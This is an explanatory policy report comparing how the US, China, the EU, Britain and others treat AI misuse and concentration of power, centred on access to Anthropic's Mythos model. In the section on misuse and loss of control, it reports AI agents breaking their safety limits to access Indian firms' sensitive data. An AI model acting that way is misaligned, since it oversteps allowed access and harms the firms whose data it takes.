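# How governments treat AI misuse and concentration of power, and whether they can be trusted with powerful AI

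## What governments mean by misuse, concentration and trust

AI policy is the set of laws, plans and agreements that governments use to try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two dangers recur in these documents. Powerful AI could spread to people who use it to do harm, or a few companies, countries or officials could come to control it. Reducing the first danger tends to increase the second, because the obvious way to keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it is to let fewer people have it. If a government offers to choose who gets access, people may also ask why they should trust it.

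### Misuse and the three kinds of concentration

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, by criminals, companies or states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, gives the example of someone who cloned the voice of a sitting head of state and used it in automated phone calls urging voters to stay away from a primary. Intent distinguishes misuse from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop.

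Victims can find it hard to tell misuse from loss of control. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, disclosed in 2026 that AI agents (programs that act on their own to pursue a goal) had broken their safety limits and accessed sensitive data of Indian firms. According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, the agents belonged to the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. A firm that loses data this way suffers much the same harm as if a hacker had taken it. But if nobody told the agents to break in, the case is closer to loss of control, and vetting the developers' customers would not have prevented it.

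Three kinds of concentration need separate names, because a measure against one can make another worse. Market concentration is control of AI models, chips and data centres by a few companies. It is clearest in chips, where the UN panel lists steps in the supply chain at which one company holds 80% or more of the world market: ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA designs the chips that AI developers buy. Private firms also produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, so most decisions about safeguards and release were theirs.

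Geopolitical concentration is control of advanced AI by a few countries, on which the others depend. It is usually measured by compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. The panel's figures, taken from a study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, show that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in all other countries together. UN News (2026) reported that the United States "accounts for" the 75%, which is slightly imprecise because the figures are based on where the machines are located, and a foreign company may own them or rent time on them. The figures also cover only the clusters that researchers know about.

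The United States leads China by less in notable models than in compute. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13, so China made about a third of the notable models but had only 15% of the counted compute. The rest of the world has a small share of both.

CERT-In's use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, shows what dependence means in practice. The agency obtained access to the model but has tested it only on small datasets. An official told The Indian Express that the agency did not want to expose government and infrastructure data to a model on servers it had little control over. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned more broadly in a UN press release of communities left "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

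Political concentration is the use of AI by a person or small group, in or out of office, to escape the checks on their power. Mass surveillance is the standard worry. A ruler who wants to watch a whole population has always needed many people to do it, some of whom would refuse or talk to the press. Software that does the watching removes that obstacle. The issue came up in contract talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which Harris and Cho summarise for Congress in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions to military use of its models: fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defense secretary declared it a supply-chain risk.

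None of this proves that the department planned mass surveillance, but it does show how the kinds of concentration interact. For a while, a private company's refusal limited what the state could do, which is a strange amount of power for a company to hold. The check was also weak, because the market was not concentrated enough for one company's refusal to stop the government. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

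### Why reducing one danger feeds the other

The UN panel sorts models by how much of them the developer publishes, and this shows the mechanism most clearly. The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model) on its own servers, and outsiders can only send requests. The panel rates outsiders' control over such a model as "none" and the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient". Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the panel rates outsiders' control as "medium". It rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none", because users can retrain the model for malicious purposes and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back.

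Mythos is a good example because within three months of 2026 its developer and the US government tried one policy on it and came close to a second. The panel reports that in the first weeks of testing that spring, the most advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Knowing about any of these flaws helps defenders patch it, but it also lets attackers exploit it if they get there first.

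If Anthropic had published the weights, CERT-In could have run the model on its own machines and scanned whatever it liked, and no foreign company or ministry could have cut it off. The panel calls this the sovereignty advantage of open weights. But criminals would have had the model on the same day and could have removed its safeguards. A simultaneous release favours attackers for at least some months, because they need only one unpatched copy of a program, while defenders have to patch every copy. The panel also judges that the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) is especially exposed to misuse, because it has fewer means of defence and recovery. Open release therefore carries the greatest security risk for the countries whose independence it would increase most. Even then, they would not be fully independent, because a large model needs large machines,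 and by the panel's figures only a tenth of the counted computing capacity is outside the United States and China.

Anthropic chose licensed access. Nolan (2026) reported on April 7 that the company was giving a preview to selected technology and security firms because it was concerned that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Apple were among the roughly 50 initial partners in the programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations that had to meet its security requirements. That is a large defensive gain if the company's own count is accurate. A licensee can still leak or abuse access, but licensing keeps the number of suspects small and lets the developer shut an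 account.

The drawback is that one company decides who gets access, and the first to get it were mostly firms that already dominate their markets. India had to wait. In April its finance minister was telling banks to prepare their defences against a model that no Indian agency could yet test. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists the country among the new participants, along with Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. All of these countries have access on terms that others can change.

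Under the third policy, government custody, the state decides who may use a model or keeps it for its own agencies. The United States came close to this with Mythos for eighteen days in June, though no government has taken the model over outright. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to Mythos or to Fable, a sister model meant for the general public. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. About two weeks later the government let it supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and on June 30 the department lifted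 the controls. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Custody of this kind does the most to keep a model from outside attackers, but it also concentrates control the most. With one letter, a single department took away a tool that organisations in more than fifteen countries had just received or were about to receive. Nor is "the government" a single careful owner. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology chiefs at US agencies said they had no clear direction on how to get or use the model. Two weeks later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that even the National Security Agency, America's signals-intelligence service, had lost part of its access. Whoever sets such limits gains power over other parts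 of the same state, so custody begins to concentrate political power.

Restricting access to a model reduces the danger of misuse only from those denied access. Those who keep access, including states, can still misuse it. The Financial Times reported on June 4, in a story relayed by The Indian Express, that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. An American official would call that intelligence work, but the owner of a targeted network might well call it misuse.

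The trade-off can be partly eased. Fable was an attempt to sell most of a powerful model's usefulness to everyone while blocking the dangerous part. This approach spreads access without changing who controls the model, and it depends on the blocks holding. Harris and Cho cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government and had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. AI agents are also improving quickly. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. If other developers follow at a similar pace, licensing and custody give defenders a head start of uncertain length, and governments would have to make the same choice again for the next model.

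### Three kinds of trust

Governments often use the word "trust" when discussing AI, and it refers to at least three largely unrelated relationships.

The public's trust in AI is a belief that a product works, gives accurate answers and does no harm. More trust is not always better. The UN panel notes that users often mistake a chatbot's confident tone for reliability, although fluent text is much easier to produce than accurate text. A sensible policy would try to match trust to performance, which requires independent testing. The panel says that government experts currently see mainly the test data that developers choose to share.

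The public's trust in governments that manage AI depends on whether people think officials mean well and whether they think officials know what they are doing. The panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up, which gives people some reason to doubt officials' competence. Courts, elections and a free press exist to address doubts about officials' intentions, which product testing cannot settle. The Pentagon dispute shows that trust in AI and trust in government can differ. Harris and Cho report that after the government turned on Anthropic, its Claude app became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and that users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT when OpenAI struck its own deal with the Pentagon. App downloads are weak evidence, and many people were probably just curious. Still, those who swapped one chatbot for another had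 evidently not lost faith in AI, but objected to what a government might do with it or to a company that seemed too willing to help.

Trust between governments concerns whether a rival will keep a promise it could profit by breaking, or whether a supplier's government will interfere with the supply. Good intentions are hard to demonstrate across a border, so governments usually rely on verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. CERT-In's small datasets reflect a lack of such trust between two countries on good terms. The agency's stated worry was about the company's servers, but after June any foreign user of Mythos also had to consider what the Commerce Department might do.

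In the American order, "trusted" is a status that an official gives a company and can take away, so the order's "trusted partners" belong to none of the categories above.

If a government confuses these senses of trust, it can promise "trustworthy AI" and deliver safety tests that address the product but leave open who controls it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act in *The Digital Gorilla*. The Act sorts systems by the risk of each application, a method borrowed from product-safety law. They argue that this method directs scrutiny at particular uses and leaves concentrated power further up the supply chain "comparatively underexamined". Their proposal to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, is more contestable because, at least in the Mythos affair, people made each decision about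 access.

### What each kind of document can bind a state to do

Governments set out their views on these dangers in documents that vary widely in authority. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating AI. It can direct budgets and ministries, but it creates no duty that a citizen or another state could enforce, and the next government can drop it. China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues group it with American and European programmes that treat AI mainly as industrial policy, so a strategy may leave out concentration of power more because of its purpose than because of the government's opinion. Poorer countries often don't address the subject because they have no strategy. Fewer than a third of developing countries have one, according to UN trade and development figures that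 the panel cites.

A law is binding within one jurisdiction. Regulators and courts can enforce it against companies and, where the law allows, against the state. The law need not be about AI. In August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic for violating constitutional rights and the ordinary rules of administrative procedure. In September, an appeals court upheld the other designation, which rests on a different statute, so the Pentagon may still keep the company's products out of its systems.

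Intergovernmental statements, such as the declarations from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, are texts that several governments issue together, usually without legal force. Their commitments are voluntary and depend on reputation and goodwill. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and their obligations depend on its wording. For example, "shall prohibit" imposes a duty, while "shall endeavour to promote" leaves a government wide discretion. Treaties rarely bind companies directly, so each state has to pass or apply its own law to make them comply. Most treaties let members withdraw, and few give anyone the power to punish a large state that breaks the rules.

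A document's form is a poor guide to how much it changes. On June 2, 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which government and industry would evaluate frontier models together. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which relied on existing export-control powers, took two models offline worldwide. The UN panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding legislation to codes of ethics, and finds that they rarely come with any measure of whether they work.

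Even a binding AI law or treaty may not cover the uses that matter most for political concentration. A national-security exemption excludes military, intelligence or security uses, leaving the state free of those rules where outsiders can see least. The General Assembly resolution that set up the scientific panel similarly confines it to the non-military domain, so the panel can count the world's AI clusters but has no mandate to assess how armies use them.

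## How the United States and China treat the two risks

Nine tenths of the computing power counted by the UN panel is in the United States or China, so these two governments' choices affect other countries. Each government has published strategies that warn of both misuse and concentration of power. This section compares whom each government expects to misuse AI, whose concentration of power it considers dangerous, who it thinks should hold the technology, and what limits it accepts on itself.

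### American policy from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president make demands on industry. Developers who trained a model above a very high compute threshold had to tell the government and share their safety test results, but they did not need permission to release anything. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and his officials later wrote that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

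That phrase comes from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the fullest statement of the administration's strategy. Its stated aim is "global dominance", and most of it is about building faster. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) is a list of requests to Congress and has no effect until Congress acts on them.

By June 2026 the US government again wanted to examine frontier models before release. Under Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government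 choose together.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a full circle in 17 months. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, similarly accused the administration in Newsday of redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". But the new review only partly restores Biden's system. Biden's reporting was compulsory and depended on a published threshold, while Trump's review is voluntary and its threshold is secret. The government can now examine the model itself, though, whereas Biden's order asked mainly for information about it. A hacking test is probably a better guide to danger than the amount of compute, but outsiders can't check where the NSA has set the threshold. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump on September 9 to publish the framework and objected to a confidential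 process that gives the government priority access.

### What companies promised in the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

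- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks them again from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That last promise is about loss of control more than misuse, and it applies to the case of the Indian firms whose data AI agents accessed.

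Each company finds its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. An auditor who relies on a client for fees has a reason to go easy on them. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and governments responded with licences, common standards and legal liability. The accord provides none of these, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish what the auditor finds.

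Trump called the deal "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains that the deal lacks the force of federal law, carries no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. However, the Federal Trade Commission can already pursue companies for deceptive claims, so it might act against a signatory that lied about having an auditor, though probably not against one that openly dismissed its auditor.

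In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though questions remain. One argument for it is speed, since testing methods change faster than statutes. Six rival companies have also agreed on one basic structure, and the signatories accept that Congress might later turn it into law. But Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, did not sign. Although the president signed, all four duties fall on the companies.

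### China's texts and their standing

In October 2023, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short diplomatic statement of principles. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after the American plan, and offers other countries cooperation on infrastructure, open-source software and training. That September, Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical catalogue of risks and remedies that, like the other two documents, is not a law.

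Xi's speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), has the highest authority behind it and the least detail. According to a forum of specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), officials use careful language in such speeches to signal ambitions and policy guidance, and companies then interpret that language because they may benefit from following the guidance. A Chinese speech can therefore change company behaviour without imposing any legal duty, much as the accord is supposed to in Washington.

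### Whom each government expects to misuse AI

In the Action Plan, the White House worries mainly about foreign adversaries and "malicious actors". The plan's security chapter, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models with their developers. The evaluations are to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The reasoning is that American models are ahead, so their dangerous capabilities show what adversaries will soon have. CAISI is also to check foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways in).

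The plan is stricter about biology. Someone who designs a pathogen with an AI model still needs genetic material, which companies sell made to order. The White House wants every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers. It wants this requirement enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation". It also wants suppliers to have a way to share data about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for someone refused by one supplier to try another. Regulating these orders is sensible because they are a physical step that a supplier can stop. However, the requirement would not cover laboratories that have only private funding, and the developers of AI models have no comparable duty.

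The June order also covers domestic criminals. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing fraud and hacking laws. Prosecutors can use these laws only after a crime and only against people the police can find, so the laws do little about a foreign intelligence service.

China's Initiative names terrorists, extremist forces and cross-border criminal gangs, a list American officials would be unlikely to dispute. The Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control in language close to the West's. In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

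The two governments differ on political speech. China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A provider has to stop its chatbot from helping a user write a leaflet against one-party rule, much as it has to stop it from helping with fraud, so a peaceful critic can count as a misuser. The American government also takes an interest in what chatbots write about politics, but in its March recommendations it asked Congress to stop federal officials from forcing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons.

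### Whose concentration of power counts as a danger

The White House wants the United States to dominate AI and sees Chinese dominance as a danger. The Action Plan offers the full set of American hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Its stated aim is to stop rivals from making America's allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". American officials therefore accept that dependence on one supplier is a problem, at least when the supplier is Chinese.

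At the Delhi summit in February 2026, American officials went further and offered allies "sovereign" AI while rejecting global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country that runs American models in its own data centres gains some control over its data, but it still needs American permission for the next shipment of chips. The Action Plan also proposes chips that can report their location, and pressure on allies that sell China goods America will not sell it. The United States would apply that pressure through tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

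Market concentration gets less attention, and the White House tends to blame regulation for it. The plan quotes Vice President Vance's warning that heavy rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents", because a large company can afford lawyers that a start-up can't. This is a fair objection to rules with high fixed costs, but it doesn't explain why only one company makes the machines for the most advanced chips. The plan suggests modest remedies, including a market where small firms could buy computing time without long contracts, wider access for researchers, and support for open models. The March recommendations mention antitrust law only to exempt copyright holders who bargain collectively with AI companies.

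China has less compute than the United States. In the Initiative, it opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, and said every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country". He also asked other governments to oppose "overstretching" national security, by which he meant the American-led restrictions that keep the best chips from China.

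Xi's complaint that "national security" can cover almost anything has some merit, but it would be stronger if he also applied it to China. Since 2014 his government has followed a "holistic" concept of national security that includes politics, the economy, culture and technology, and puts the Communist Party's hold on power at the centre. China also requires export licences for several rare-earth metals that foreign manufacturers need.

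### Who should hold the technology

Both governments favour open-weight models, though they disagree on much else, and each would like the world to build on its own country's models. The White House says in the Action Plan that open models suit firms and governments that cannot send sensitive data to an outside vendor, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard that others build on. Xi called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to support openness, as DW reports that their cheaper models are winning users abroad.

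Neither government has worked out what to do when a model is too dangerous to publish. The White House leaves the decision on release "fundamentally up to the developer". The Framework lists open release among its sources of risk, but China's diplomatic texts promote it with few caveats. Both governments encourage open release, but licensing and custody would be useless for an open model that could hack as well as Mythos.

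In the United States, private companies own the closed models, the government sees them early, and allies buy access. China's approach differs abroad and at home. Abroad, Xi wants a larger role for the United Nations and more help for the Global South, partly through WAICO, a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These would be useful, but training places do not give a country computing power. At home, companies build the models under state supervision. A service offered to the public that could sway opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator.

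### What limits each state accepts on itself

American officials have proposed or accepted three limits in these texts, and each is narrower than it looks. In March the White House asked Congress to bar the government from coercing AI providers over content, and to give citizens a way to seek redress if an agency tries. This would be a real check if Congress passed it. But the Action Plan tells agencies to buy only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias", and an official has to judge what counts as bias. A company that wants federal contracts then has a reason to please that official even without being coerced.

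The second limit is in the June order, where Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licences for new models. This clause gives developers less protection than it might suggest, because another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later for its order on Mythos. The June order also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

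The third concerns agencies' own use of AI. The Action Plan presents it as progress that the White House budget office cut the "onerous rules" Biden had placed on agencies. The replacement guidance, from April 2025, keeps some minimum checks for uses with serious effects on people, such as decisions about benefits, but excludes national-security systems.

The seven chapters of the March recommendations do not cover mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the two exceptions that Anthropic says it asked the Pentagon for. The recommendations would let American states keep rules on their own police forces' use of AI. Courts and laws older than the AI strategies fill part of the gap and provide most of the limits on the federal government. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two measures against Anthropic, but a court can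 apply these limits only when someone knows enough to sue.

China also has legal limits on how the state collects personal data. Its 2021 personal information law bars state bodies from collecting more than their legal duties require, though they don't have to inform people when doing so would interfere with those duties. These limits are hard to enforce because Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership, so a citizen who challenges state surveillance has no independent judge to go to. The 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese developer would find it hard to publicly refuse the security services the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. In 2018 the legislature also removed the limit on presidential terms. Xi promises that AI will stay "always under human control", but he doesn't specify which people will control it or who will control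 them.

### The best case for each position, and its weak point

The American position is strongest when compared with a central licensing office. Such an office would favour large firms and could slow useful products for years, and a future president could use it against companies he disliked. The White House prefers to leave models with competing companies, stop misuse at specific points such as DNA orders, and punish criminals. Supporters of this position would add that if some country has to lead, it should be one where a company can sue the defence department and win at least part of its case.

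The main objection is that the government did act as a licensing office in June 2026, but without published criteria. Officials have wide discretion in a voluntary system if the president can still shut a product down, and companies may obey informal requests because they fear what would follow a refusal. An American official could reply that the order on Mythos lasted eighteen days, concerned an unusually dangerous model, and was issued under a law that Congress had passed. This is a reasonable answer to Americans, who can vote and sue, but it offers little to an Indian bank or a French hospital that lost access and could do neither.

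China's position is persuasive because of the American share of the world's compute and because of that same episode. A poor country that builds on a downloaded Chinese model gains some independence, since nobody abroad can switch the model off. A rule that every state may develop AI also sounds fairer than an alliance whose terms the United States sets.

Critics answer that the Chinese government opposes monopoly abroad while keeping a monopoly on political power at home, which AI makes easier to keep. They also suspect self-interest, since the country that is behind usually wants the leader to share. Beijing usually replies that each nation chooses its own political system without interference, and that a Kenyan who downloads a Chinese model does not become subject to Chinese rule. The point about the Kenyan is right, though content rules can shape a model's answers before export. That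 is why the American plan has CAISI test Chinese models for Party talking points, but users can retrain an open model to remove some of that influence. The reply does not answer the criticism about political power at home. A government could share AI with the whole world and still use it to make itself impossible to remove, and under the principle of non-interference, other countries should not object.

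Self-interest alone does not make either position wrong, but it suggests that each would change with the balance of power. If China had 75% of the compute, American officials would probably argue for sharing, and Xi might no longer warn against one country dominating AI.

### Changes since September

American policy has continued to change since the accord. On the day he signed it, Trump also ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. Five days later he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that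 the group has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", so the apparent agreement on a single American position may be temporary. Clayton's appointment also means that coordination is led by an official whose agencies do much of their work in secret.

The Democrats did well in the midterm elections of November 3 and will control Congress from January. Trump first responded on November 6, writing that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* also reports that the Justice Department has created a task force on crimes that involve advanced AI. The task force targets foreign adversaries and domestic individuals and organisations, which matches the list in the June order. Neither step limits what the federal government may do. Xi's July speech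 is the most recent Chinese text compared here, and he gave it while the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under Trump.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who is expected to misuse AI? | Foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals | Terrorists, extremists and criminals; foreign states that interfere; at home, also people who challenge Party rule |
| Whose concentration of power is a danger? | China's; regulators who entrench large firms; officials who censor | That of the United States and its allies, and of foreign technology monopolies |
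| Who should hold the technology? | Private American companies, with early government access and exports to allies; open models welcome | All countries, through open models and the UN; at home, companies under state supervision |
| What limits does the state accept on itself? | A proposed ban on coercing AI providers over content; no compulsory licensing under the June order; older constitutional limits that courts enforce | Data-protection duties on paper, without independent courts to enforce them |

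## How Europe, India, Africa and other governments treat the two risks

Most governments build neither frontier models nor the chips that run them, so they face both risks as customers. They had no say in whether Mythos was built or who received it first. They can still decide what AI companies may sell in their countries and how their own police may use it. The European Union has used these powers the most, while India, Brazil and many African governments put more hope in having their own alternatives to foreign AI.

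### What the European Union forbids

The AI Act binds every EU member state directly. Article 5 bans the sale or use of AI for certain practices, some of which would appeal more to governments than to companies. The best known is social scoring. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, nobody may rate people on their behaviour or personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their conduct deserves. A city that used such a score to cut a family's housing benefit over unpaid library fines would probably break both rules. The Commission's first draft in 2021 applied this ban only to public authorities, but the final text also covers companies.

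The EU's AI Act bars police from using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based only on a profile or personality traits. It bars anyone from building a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, although artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site, lists exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing terrorist attacks. In those cases, officers normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. The rules for using face recognition on recorded footage are milder.

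These bans address the concentration of political power more directly than the American or Chinese strategies do, because they stop officials from using particular surveillance tools, though the Act exempts defence and national security. Most of the Act, however, regulates products. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only three of the bans, all on police uses, are based on the EU's power to protect personal data, while the others are based on its power over the single market.

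Enforcement has been slow. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported that a year later no authority had announced any action under them. It also reported that several authorities within a country may share responsibility for enforcement. Companies may have withdrawn the banned products before the bans took effect. But regulators also have reasons to hesitate before acting against their own country's police, and the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

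In July 2026 the EU added two bans, which apply from December 2. One covers AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Both concern misuse by private people and the firms that supply their AI systems.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

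The EU's lawmakers created a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for frontier AI rather than banning any model. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on it. A risk is systemic when it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread through those products and harm public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

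Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would cross that threshold in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it handles.

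A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists, but can test capabilities only afterwards. Compute is a rough guide to danger because better methods get the same ability out of fewer operations. In a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the drafters therefore asked for the threshold to change with algorithms and hardware, and for capability benchmarks to supplement it. The Commission can make such changes without a new law.

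A developer in this class has to test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. Most start-ups stay below the threshold and so don't have these duties, which partly answers Vice President Vance's complaint that heavy rules favour incumbents.

The Act does little about market concentration itself. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that a handful of companies develop such models, but under the Act this only determines who must comply. The number of users can count towards designation, but mainly because a fault in a widely used model would spread further.

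Competition law covers the rest. The EU treaties allow a company to hold a dominant position as long as it does not abuse it, and abuse cases take years. To move faster, the EU passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022, which places fixed duties on the largest platforms. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, reports that in November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations under that law into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Cloud computing is a sensible target because many AI developers and their customers rent it from the same few firms. The investigations do not cover the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and European officials have little reason to break up the one monopoly that gives them leverage.

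### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a Dutch study of other countries' policies, describes Britain as "an investment giant with a light regulatory approach" that has a state-backed testing institute. The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

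The institute was originally meant to study hacking and weapons, loss of control, and effects on society, including biased output. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, the government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes.

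Renaming the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute moved its work towards misuse, because "security" suggests an attacker. Fraud involves an attacker, but a biased benefits system can harm thousands of people without anyone intending it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the loss of bias from the renamed institute's remit. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the staff kept working on loss of control and on how models influence people.

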